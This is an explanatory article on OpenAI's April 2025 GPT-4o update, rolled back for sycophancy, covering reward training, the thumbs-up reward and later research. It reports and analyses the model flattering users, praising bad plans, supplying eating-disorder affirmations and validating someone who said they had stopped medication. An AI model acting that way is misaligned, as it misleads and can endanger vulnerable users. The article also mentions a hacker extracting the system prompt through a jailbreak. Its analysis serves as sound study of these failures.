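# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and its user-feedback reward signal

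## How is a chatbot trained to behave, and what is sycophancy?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed bad or dangerous ideas. OpenAI partly blamed a reward it had added to training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click under an answer. To judge that explanation, readers need to know roughly how companies train chatbots and what researchers mean by sycophancy, the usual word for this behavior.

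GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, as VentureBeat (2025) described it, so most people got it without choosing it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the update, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million. The name covered a series of differently trained models, so someone who used GPT-4o for a year talked to several of them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record changes to GPT-4o in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025. Some of the notes were vague. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the new version but that the company could not yet specify how the answers differed. OpenAI announced more enthusiastic emoji use in January 2025, then fewer emoji in March. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

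### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, engineers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not consistently answer questions. Post-training then shapes the assistant's manner and teaches it rules to follow.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of training applied to a base model. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI researchers had already used this sequence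 in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how they fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by human labelers and then collected rankings of the model's outputs for the next stage.

Fine-tuning gives the model good answers to copy, while reinforcement learning only grades the model's own answers. Any feature that raises the grade will tend to become more common, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

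Each major update to GPT-4o involved a new round of post-training. OpenAI counted five such updates between the model's launch in May 2024 and the start of May 2025, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. Its staff often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model for evaluation.

### Reward signals and weights

OpenAI named several considerations for grading an answer: whether it is correct, helpful, and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave. These can conflict. A refusal to help with something dangerous may be safe and fit the *Model Spec*, but the person who asked will probably dislike it.

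Developers settle such conflicts by giving each reward signal a weight. In the simplest scheme, the final score is a weighted sum, so raising one weight makes the others count for relatively less. OpenAI's posts on the update give no weights, but Meta has published an example. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The versions differed in the weight (0, 0.1 or 0.3) on a third reward, for answers likely to attract a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a message. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights determined how much of the training went to each aim.

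Programs can check a few qualities of a response automatically, for example by running code against tests or verifying a proof. No such check exists for tone, tact or general usefulness, so developers rely on human judgment.

### How a reward model is learned

People cannot grade every answer that a model generates in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge an answer. It usually learns from comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers use comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Some early projects let raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers still reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers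 before training the reward model.

Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring y to a rival answer y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

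If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the raters' choices.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so a high score means only that an answer was better than the alternatives shown. Lambert points out that a model can learn from a comparison even when every answer in it is wrong. The score also reflects whatever influenced the raters. *Lecture 8*, from the material that accompanies Lambert's book, lists some of these influences, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the rater's psychology and culture and the design of the screen. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conclude in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if raters favor answers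 that affirm the stance in the prompt, the learned reward will favor agreement too.

### Paid raters, voting users and thumbs

Who the raters are and what they see makes a considerable difference. Companies commonly hire them through data vendors, under contracts with long written instructions that cover many corner cases. Paid raters work through the pairs of responses they are assigned, including the dull ones, and the company can tell them what "better" should mean. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, chose the more helpful of two responses as if they had written the requests themselves.

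Ordinary users also compare answers. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses side by side and asks which is better, and visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena vote between answers that usually come from different models. These users ask their own questions and have no set rules for judging the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an Arena voter may simply pick the response they prefer, while an annotator in a study of values across countries may judge the same pair more cautiously. Users on both sites still compare two answers to the same prompt while in the same mood, so being cheerful or annoyed for unrelated reasons gives them no particular reason to favor either.

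Thumbs data lack that control because the user sees only one answer and clicks up, clicks down or, nearly always, does nothing. A thumbs-up cannot show whether another answer would have been better, and it may reflect satisfaction with the whole conversation or relief that a task is over. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper from Meta on chat models in live use, lists several such distortions. Users tended to skip the button when the model asked a clarifying question and to click once it gave a concrete answer. They often clicked at the end of a chat, while saying thank you or good night. The ratio of positive to negative clicks also varied considerably between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict clicks fairly well from the type of conversation alone, regardless of the answer's quality.

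Users also rarely click feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* found thumbs ratings on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, in a coding assistant called Cider Chat. Love reactions are rarer. Han and colleagues put them at roughly 0.1% of messages, clustered in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

 The clicks counted in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) came from about 120 conversations, 2% of the total.

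The best public evidence on who gives feedback in ChatGPT is a survey in *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024). It questioned 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of them recruited because they gave feedback. About 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and daily users were somewhat more likely to have done so. Among the 78 who had used none of the feedback buttons, the most common reason was not knowing that they existed. The sample was young and mostly male, and Cooper and Zafiroglu do not claim that it represents ChatGPT's users, but the results suggest that habitual users have disproportionate influence.

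A click needs some processing before it can serve as a reward. Han and colleagues built a dataset of a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation and a label of 1 if the response had received a heart or 0 if it had not. Hearts were so rare that the team raised their share of the data to 10%. They used the predicted probability of a heart as the reward. Neither of OpenAI's two posts describes how the company turned thumbs data into a reward.

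Thumbs data also bears directly on sycophancy because the person who rates the answer is the one who wrote the prompt, an arrangement that can be called author-coupled rating. This hardly matters if the prompt asked for a pancake recipe, but a user who asks about a business plan they have spent a year on has a stake in the answer. Because of the risk of sycophancy, Lambert lists it as an open question, inspired by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whether the same person should write the prompt and rate the answers. Users who vote between two answers to their own question are in the same position. So were the labelers in Anthropic's early work who held the conversations they rated, though they presumably had less at stake.

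### When agreement is sycophancy

A language model is sycophantic when it puts pleasing the user ahead of truth or the user's own interest, whether by flattery, agreement or validation. Researchers usually need a narrower definition to measure this. Shapira and colleagues take prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief and count how often the model endorses it. They exclude errors unrelated to the user's stance, such as giving every user the wrong capital of Australia. A model that answers "Canberra" but gives way when a user insists on Sydney is being sycophantic.

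Agreeing is often the right thing to do, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement: validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. For example, a model's agreement is warranted when it confirms a user's statement that antibiotics do not cure colds, but inappropriate when it praises a user's plan to treat a cold with leftover antibiotics, even if the wording seems kindly meant.

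To apply the definition, an automated grader labels each claim for validity, with separate labels for contested claims, matters of faith or value, and personal experiences that others can't check. The grader then places the model's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction, even if it simply doesn't mention the problem. Strongly challenging a valid claim is also a fault, called inappropriate pushback.

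Definitions of sycophancy based on a chatbot's claims are harder to apply to flattery. Many people would call it flattery if a chatbot kept telling users their questions were brilliant, but such remarks assert almost nothing that a grader could check. OpenAI used "sycophancy" broadly when it described the April update, including validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It first published the document in May 2024 and revised it in February and April 2025, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents. The version dated April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". OpenAI wrote there that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them or agree with them all ..." On objective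 questions, the facts in an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". When users ask for criticism of their work, the model should act as a firm sounding board "rather than a sponge that doles out praise".

The worked examples are fairly strict. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. The approved answer is warm about the poem, suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions that the lines depart from the traditional 5-7-5 syllables. An answer that is only warm counts as a violation because it doesn't mention the syllable pattern. The rule was a default that developers and users could override only by explicit instruction, so a user's evident hope for praise would not have been enough.

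In the same document, OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A written rule changes a model's behavior only as far as training rewards following it. In GPT-4o's training, adherence to the Model Spec was one of several considerations, including whether users liked the answer.

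## What happened between 24 April and 2 May 2025?

OpenAI began sending the new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that the company called the version HH internally. On Friday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". In the release notes, OpenAI wrote that the model would choose better when to save memories, solve technical problems better and be "more proactive" in conversation. It called the changes in the model's manner subtle.

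On April 22, two days before the rollout, Crouse (2025) reported in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* that users found GPT-4o too eager to please after its March 27 update. Romero (2025), in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells*, describes about ten days of growing complaints, then a steep rise after Altman's announcement. The April update evidently made an existing problem much worse, so a screenshot from that week might show the older model, especially if the user posted it before the rollout reached everyone.

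According to PC Gamer (2025), Altman agreed in a post on April 25 that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering heavily) and promised a fix. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he thought parts of it were very good. He promised some fixes that day and others during the week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company had decided by Sunday to withdraw the update, but Altman's post did not mention this.

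### What users saw

Most of the public evidence is screenshots that users posted on X and Reddit. They show roughly four kinds of behavior: flattery, support for bad plans, validation of delusions and encouragement of anger. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

Flattery is the best documented problem, partly because a reporter encountered it in her own work. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, asked ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline and got increasingly extravagant answers, which called her material "absolutely pivotal" and praised her "great instincts". She enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. Josh Whiton, who describes himself as an AI philosopher, asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled and ungrammatical English. ChatGPT called him "unusually sharp"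 and put his IQ at 130 to 145 (VentureBeat, 2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who told ChatGPT that it had become sycophantic and was praised for unusual self-awareness in noticing.

The examples of bad plans are mostly jokes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". This is weak evidence, since a polite friend might say the same. ChatGPT's response to another joke went much further. A Reddit user pitched a business selling literal "shit on a stick" and reported that ChatGPT had called the idea genius and advised putting $30,000 into it. The developer Willison (2025) quotes the reply at length. In it, ChatGPT praised the user's thinking on production, safety and marketing, and described the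 product as "performance art disguised as a gag gift". The user also shared the prompt, so other people could try it.

In the most widely reported of these exchanges, a user claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT answered that the choice was "not 'wrong'" and that it showed what the user valued. CNN (2025), the BBC and DeepLearning.AI all described the exchange, but none of them reported that anyone else had received the same answer, so their coverage rests on a single screenshot. The exchange is also weak evidence of danger, because the story was plainly invented and no decision depended on the reply.

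A more worrying exchange, which DeepLearning.AI credits to Bloomberg, involved a user pretending to have an eating disorder. The user described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate that state. ChatGPT supplied them, including one about the "clean burn of hunger". Someone who was really ill could have typed the same request.

CNN quotes an exchange in which a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped their meds and gone through a spiritual awakening. ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you," and added that it honored their journey. In the BBC's report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken traces the story to a Reddit post and notes that OpenAI declined to comment on the case. Neither outlet established whether the user had actually stopped taking medication.

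In the second story, the X account AISafetyMemes, which often criticizes AI companies, posted an exchange in which the user said they had stopped taking medication and left their family for sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the user on "taking control of your own life" and said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. VentureBeat presented this as an example prompt and, in a later article, described the user as pretending to hold paranoid delusions. The exchange is therefore evidence of how the model could respond to a person with psychosis, but it does not show that the update harmed such a person.

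Del Valle reports in *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* that an editor at The Verge entered the same text and got a more measured answer. The coverage describes no other attempt to repeat one of these exchanges, and this one is largely inconclusive. The article quotes Altman's Sunday post, so OpenAI may already have changed the model's instructions by the time the editor tried the prompt. A chatbot can also answer the same prompt differently each time, and a screenshot may not show the user's saved memories or custom instructions.

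Del Valle also reports that a user told ChatGPT they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". The model called this "incredibly powerful" and told the user they were claiming "not just connection to God but identity as God". The evidence was again a single screenshot, but Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes another user who talked to GPT-4o for an hour and said it began insisting that they were a divine messenger. After the rollback, the CNN reporter Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It answered that there was no evidence that any human was literally a deity. This was a better answer, but Stewart's question was easier because she asked for an opinion, whereas the earlier user had announced a belief.

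The public evidence that the update encouraged anger is the thinnest. Gerken mentions screenshots in which ChatGPT supposedly praised a user for being angry at someone who had asked them for directions. A Reddit user gave a secondhand account of a friend with relationship problems who asked ChatGPT for help and was told that all their negative thoughts were correct and that they should break up. Another user posted several screenshots of a conversation that they said ended in an "open endorsement" of terrorism, but VentureBeat's report of this did not quote the chatbot. OpenAI provided better evidence when it later listed encouraging anger among the update's faults, since it could see far more conversations than any reporter.

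Outsiders had little chance to measure how common any of this was. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), the update was available only in ChatGPT and not through the API, which lets developers send prompts to a model from their own programs. Testers had to use the chat window and had only a few days. Individual screenshots may be staged, selective or missing context, but the general pattern is not in serious doubt, because OpenAI confirmed it and withdrew the model.

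### The system-prompt patch

OpenAI's first fix, late on Sunday, April 27, changed GPT-4o's system prompt but not the model itself. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that a company places before the user's conversation, normally out of sight. The model processes these instructions along with the user's messages each time it answers, so new wording can change its behavior without retraining, as soon as the company's servers start using it.

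OpenAI did not publish the old or new wording of the prompt. The circulating copies come from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who said he had tricked the model into revealing its instructions. CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), a file in an online collection of leaked prompts, has the fullest text, dated the afternoon of Monday, April 28. Goldman describes the new version as the prompt from after the rollback, but the date suggests it was the stopgap, since the rollback had barely begun.

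The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone over the course of a conversation, "try to match the user's vibe", keep the conversation natural and show "genuine curiosity". OpenAI replaced that whole passage with one that began "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user" and told the model to be direct, avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and maintain professionalism and "grounded honesty". The remaining edits, including one to a rule about finding pictures through search, were small. The model could still ask no more than one follow-up question unless the user wanted more, but the question now had to be "general" instead of "very simple".

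The leaked text is probably genuine. Willison, Romero and Goldman all quote the same key phrases, but they all relied on Pliny, so their agreement adds little. OpenAI's own statements are better evidence. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, wrote on Monday that OpenAI had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. According to an update to Willison's post on the two prompts, OpenAI later said that the line about matching the user's vibe had not caused the problem. That denial makes sense only if the prompt contained the line.

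OpenAI's longer explanation attributed the problem to training, although McLaughlin's message could be read as blaming only a badly worded prompt. Willison at first believed that removing the "vibe" line had been part of the fix, since OpenAI had not denied it. He noted in a later update that other observers had seen the line in the prompt well before the problem started, and he described the new wording as a temporary workaround.

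A prompt can still reduce a fault that comes from training. OpenAI trains its models to follow instructions, so a sentence forbidding flattery can make a model flatter less, though the tendency remains. It is unclear how much the prompt helped in this case. McLaughlin said only that GPT-4o should be "slightly better", while OpenAI later wrote that the aim had been to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". VentureBeat reports that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session after the rollback that system prompts can shape tone but are too blunt to make a model reliably good at something like disagreeing gracefully. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that a model instructed not to be sycophantic might learn to avoid sycophancy only when it would be obvious.

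### The rollback and OpenAI's two posts

On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began replacing the model itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams responsible for ChatGPT met that day in an improvised war room at the company's San Francisco headquarters to work out what had gone wrong. The replacement took about 24 hours, which OpenAI said it needed to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. OpenAI gave no technical details, but swapping a model is generally a much bigger job than editing its instructions. The operator has to load different learned parameters onto many machines while the service keeps answering users, and switching all users at once would risk an outage. Gerken reports that free users got the old version back first, while OpenAI was still removing the update for paying customers.

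All users had the faulty model from Friday, and it kept its original instructions until late Sunday, so everyone had the unpatched version for roughly two to three days. Some users had the model from Thursday, and some still had it, with the new instructions, until about Tuesday. PC Gamer's figure of 48 hours from release to rollback is too short.

OpenAI published a brief first explanation on April 29. It said that it had restored an earlier version "with more balanced behavior" and blamed the sycophancy on focusing too much on short-term feedback. It also promised better testing and more ways for users to choose a personality. Willison called the post "relatively thin", but found it notable that OpenAI had put it on its news site at all.

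The second post, on Friday, May 2, was much longer and is the source for most of the timeline above. OpenAI described how it trains and tests updates, named the new reward based on thumbs data as one likely contributor, and said that launching the update had been the wrong call. It also admitted that it had communicated badly by not "proactively" announcing the update, which it had expected to be fairly subtle, and by including too little about the changes in the release notes. The statement about not announcing the update seems slightly inconsistent with Altman's cheerful post on launch day, though his followers learned from it only that the model was now better.

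### Which version came back

OpenAI never named the version it restored. Its posts call it "an earlier version" and "the previous GPT‑4o version". DeepLearning.AI identifies it as the November 2024 version, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but gives no source. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that ChatGPT went back to a version released in late March 2025, which employees called GG.

OpenAI almost certainly went back to the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the company chose it to keep the March update's gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI's release notes fit their account. In the April 29 entry, OpenAI wrote that it had "reverted the most recent update", and the last change to GPT-4o listed before the April update is dated March 27. Going back to the November version would also have undone the January and March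 updates.

If this is a mistake, it may have come from how OpenAI names its models. Developers can use some versions of GPT-4o under a fixed name that includes a date. OpenAI released the March version to developers under the general name chatgpt-4o-latest and said that a dated version would follow in the coming weeks. Someone looking through the dated names for the "previous" GPT-4o could easily have chosen the one from November.

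On Sunday, Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, those included GG, so OpenAI had replaced the April update with a version that its chief executive had just called too sycophantic.

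## What did OpenAI say caused it, and how well is that established?

OpenAI's explanation, two short paragraphs in its May 2 post, makes several claims that need different kinds of evidence. OpenAI said the April update combined changes "to better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data, among others". Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback likely made the shift larger, because it can sometimes favor agreeable answers.

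OpenAI stated without hedging that the update had an additional reward signal, which its engineers could confirm by looking at the training setup. It hedged all its claims about what the changes did to the model in April. Its "early assessment" was that they "may have" tipped the balance, it used "we believe" for the weakening of the primary signal, and it called the amplification "likely". Franzen (2025), in *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, noted that the company did not blame the thumbs data outright.

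OpenAI apparently believes that the new reward did damage both by weakening the primary signal and because users reward agreement. If weakening the primary signal caused the damage, almost any extra reward with enough weight might have done the same, even one for tidy formatting, whereas if users' preference for agreement caused it, the problem was the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data themselves. OpenAI gave no estimate of how much either contributed.

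OpenAI wrote that "these changes" weakened the primary reward signal, but of the three changes it named, only the use of user feedback plainly involved a reward. Memory and fresher data could have weakened the primary signal only indirectly, perhaps by changing the mix of prompts so that the signal graded a smaller share of the training. OpenAI did not describe such an effect.

OpenAI's claim that each change looked good alone does not show that each was harmless by itself, or that the combination was to blame. OpenAI admitted that its release process had no specific evaluation for sycophancy. If the individual changes went through similar tests, a model trained with only the thumbs reward could have been badly sycophantic and still have looked like an improvement.

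### What was new about the thumbs reward?

Three days earlier, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation in its April 29 post, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It did not mention a primary reward signal, memory or fresher data. It described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one of the "user signals" it normally used to teach models to apply the Model Spec. A reader of that post alone would conclude that OpenAI had given more weight to a signal it already used, whereas the May 2 post suggests that it had added a new one.

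Several outsiders took the longer post to mean that OpenAI had never used thumbs data as a reward before. This surprised Willison, because OpenAI had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the company's 2022 paper on training with human feedback, read the post the same way and said that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

Both posts can be true, because a company can use clicks without turning them into a reward, for example to find conversations that went wrong or to choose examples for fine-tuning. OpenAI also looks at them when it compares versions in an A/B test. OpenAI's August 2024 release note already mentioned experiments with "new research methods based on user feedback". Most likely, OpenAI already had the click data and only the reward was new, though "additional" could also mean a second reward made from the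 same clicks.

In a July episode of the OpenAI Podcast (2025), the host asked Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, about the sycophancy. Chen described a "very complicated mix of reward models" and gave the thumbs-up as an example of how the company trains on human feedback. Chen said such a reward can make a model more sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly". That sounds more like a problem with how the rewards were weighted than with the addition of a new one, but Chen's answer did not settle which it was.

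The March version was already too eager to please, so the reward that OpenAI added in April can explain only why the problem suddenly got worse. The explanation for the earlier flattery depends on whether thumbs data had already shaped the March version. If it had, the April update increased the influence of an existing cause. Otherwise, something else in OpenAI's training was already pushing the model in the same direction.

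The form of the reward is also unclear. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs up or thumbs down. Lambert calls this unusual but sees no reason why it could not work. The guess is sensible, and Lambert presents it as a guess. *Lecture 9*, from the material that accompanies Lambert's textbook, includes the reward model in its summary of OpenAI's post without noting that it is an inference. The lecture also states that the thumbs signal overpowered the primary rewards, whereas OpenAI wrote only that the changes weakened the primary signal's influence. Lambert's explanation is that training always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to move, which Lambert describes as an intuition.

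### What did OpenAI's own teams find?

The New York Times gives the most definite account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after OpenAI decided to withdraw the update, which employees called HH, various teams examined what had gone into it and "discovered the culprit": in training the model, they had given too much weight to the ChatGPT exchanges that users liked. The article states this as fact, without a "may have", and names one cause, while OpenAI's post names several.

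The article does not explain how the teams reached their conclusion, so it is hard to know how far the extra confidence is justified. They met only a day before OpenAI published its first explanation, which probably left too little time to retrain the model without the suspected change and test the result. The teams may have looked through the list of changes and picked the one that seemed most likely to produce flattery, which would be a reasonable way to find a suspect quickly but would not test whether it was the cause. The phrase about weight is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the weight on a reward or to the share of well-liked conversations in the training data.

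Other statements from OpenAI support the same explanation. Georgetown Law quotes Joanne Jang, the head of model behavior, as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" in its use of user feedback. Jang, Chen and the anonymous employees all worked at OpenAI and may all have been repeating the same internal finding, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. It is still some evidence, because some of the people who talked to the Times did so without the company's approval, and the article doesn't report any of them offering a different main cause.

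### What did OpenAI leave out?

OpenAI has never published the weights it gave to the reward signals, before or after the change, or said what the primary reward signal measures. It also hasn't explained how it turned a thumbs-up or thumbs-down into a score, whether the two counted equally, or how it treated the vast majority of answers, which got neither.

The most important gap is that OpenAI has not published an ablation, in which it would retrain the model without the thumbs reward and keep everything else the same. That test would come close to proving OpenAI's explanation if the flattery disappeared, and would refute it if the flattery stayed. OpenAI has also published no sycophancy scores for the April update or the March version, so there is no public measurement of the change it is trying to explain.

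OpenAI may not have needed much new training to fill this gap. It usually tests small adjustments separately, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its engineers had also made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. Models with and without the thumbs reward probably existed already, and testing a few of them for sycophancy would have been informative. OpenAI may well have run such a test after the rollback, but it has not said so.

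Nobody outside the company can do this work instead. OpenAI never offered the April update to developers, and Neowin noted when the update launched that the company was not sharing benchmark results for it. Georgetown Law observed in July 2025 that OpenAI had released only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them.

John Pressman, who writes about language models, objected at the time that the May 2 post was better than nothing but had too little detail for readers to tell "a deployment booboo" from "a five alarm fire". If OpenAI had been careless, more care would help. Pressman thought it would be worse if OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and still produced this model, presumably because that would mean good practice isn't enough. Pressman considered not knowing which had happened a bigger problem than the behavior itself.

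Pressman was right about the training. Everything OpenAI has disclosed would fit either a badly chosen weight on one reward or a general tendency of GPT-4o's training to produce flattery, and these need very different fixes. In the post, OpenAI explained more about its decision to launch, including the warning it had received and how it overruled that warning.

Lambert nevertheless calls the episode a simple training and evaluation error. Lambert reports that many respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction, but counters that the people who train model behavior at the leading laboratories did not have user retention "remotely on their radar". That is relevant but not decisive, because managers could have favored a flattering model for its retention figures even if nobody had trained it to flatter. Hill and Valentino-DeVries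 report that the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT by April 2025.

### Could memory have been the cause?

The timing suggests that memory may have contributed. On April 10, two weeks before the update, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations in new chats (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT a much better memory*, 2025). The update also changed when GPT-4o saved memories. In the May 2 post, OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Lambert takes this to mean that some people's saved information made ChatGPT more sycophantic while most people's made no difference. Such effects are hard to test for because a developer would have to invent realistic users with realistic histories.

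Researchers have since done roughly that. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American college students use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without a student's chat history. An automated judge checked whether each answer indicated any wrongdoing by the person asking, a method earlier researchers had used on posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum.

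A memory profile, which condenses the history into a few salient details, had the largest effect in three of the models, with reported increases in overly agreeable answers of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the raw conversations increased such answers by 25%, but the profiles had no significant effect. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either. Some of the effect was unrelated to the user, since synthetic conversations that belonged to none of the students still increased such answers by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

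Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger and more controlled test in October 2026. They wrote 3,298 prompts, each designed to draw inappropriate agreement when it came from a particular invented person, and gave them to 14 models. The models received the prompts either alone or after a one-paragraph profile, a conversation of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments), or both. The table gives the average change from the prompt-only condition.

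| What came before the prompt | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile of the person asking | +6.97 |
| Profile of a very different person | +0.35 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Long conversation about math and science | −1.45 |
| Long conversation with the person asking | +1.7 |
| Long conversation with a very different person | +2.2 |
| Profile of the person asking, then math and science | +2.42 |
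| Profile of the person asking, then their own conversation | +3.53 |

The models' agreeableness increased most when a description of the person asking came directly before the question. Length alone did not increase it, and not every profile did. All 14 models became more agreeable with the description, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. GPT-4o Mini is a smaller relative of GPT-4o, so its score is suggestive, but it is not the model that OpenAI withdrew.

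These results make it considerably more plausible that memory contributed. They also make OpenAI's remark that it had no evidence of a broad increase look dated, though the remark may have been accurate in May 2025. But the results do not measure what happened in April. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented people and prompts chosen to provoke agreement, and they warn that their figures do not estimate how often the problem occurs in real use, where a user's saved memory may be sparse or full of irrelevant details.

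The timing is also evidence against memory as the main cause. The new memory feature was already running before the April update, and complaints rose steeply only after the update. OpenAI did not mention any change to the memory feature when it described the fix. The feature would also have had nothing to draw on for users with no saved memories or past chats.

A more promising version of the idea is that the update made GPT-4o rely more on what it remembered. OpenAI did say that one of the changes was meant to incorporate memory better. Training the model to use more of a user's profile could have turned a modest effect into a large one, which would explain why the problem grew on April 25 and not on April 10. OpenAI could have tested this by running the update with memory on and off, but it has published no such comparison.

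### Fresher data, combinations and selection

Fresher data is the least convincing of the possible causes that OpenAI named. The company did not say whether it meant newer text for pretraining or newer conversations for post-training. Either could matter, for example if recent web pages contain more cheerful chatbot prose for a model to imitate, but this is speculation. In January 2025 OpenAI moved the end date of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and did not have to withdraw that update, which is mild evidence against fresher data as the cause.

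OpenAI's suggestion that the changes did their damage in combination is harder to assess, because "tipping the scales" could describe two different situations. The changes might each have added a little sycophancy, with a total that was finally too large to ignore. Or they might have interacted, so that the whole was worse than the sum of the parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees inappropriately 10% of the time, that the thumbs reward alone raises this to 14%, and that the memory change alone raises it to 12%. If the effects simply add up, a model with both changes should score 16%. If it scores 30%, the extra 14 points come from the interaction:

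interaction = S(both) − S(thumbs only) − S(memory only) + S(neither)

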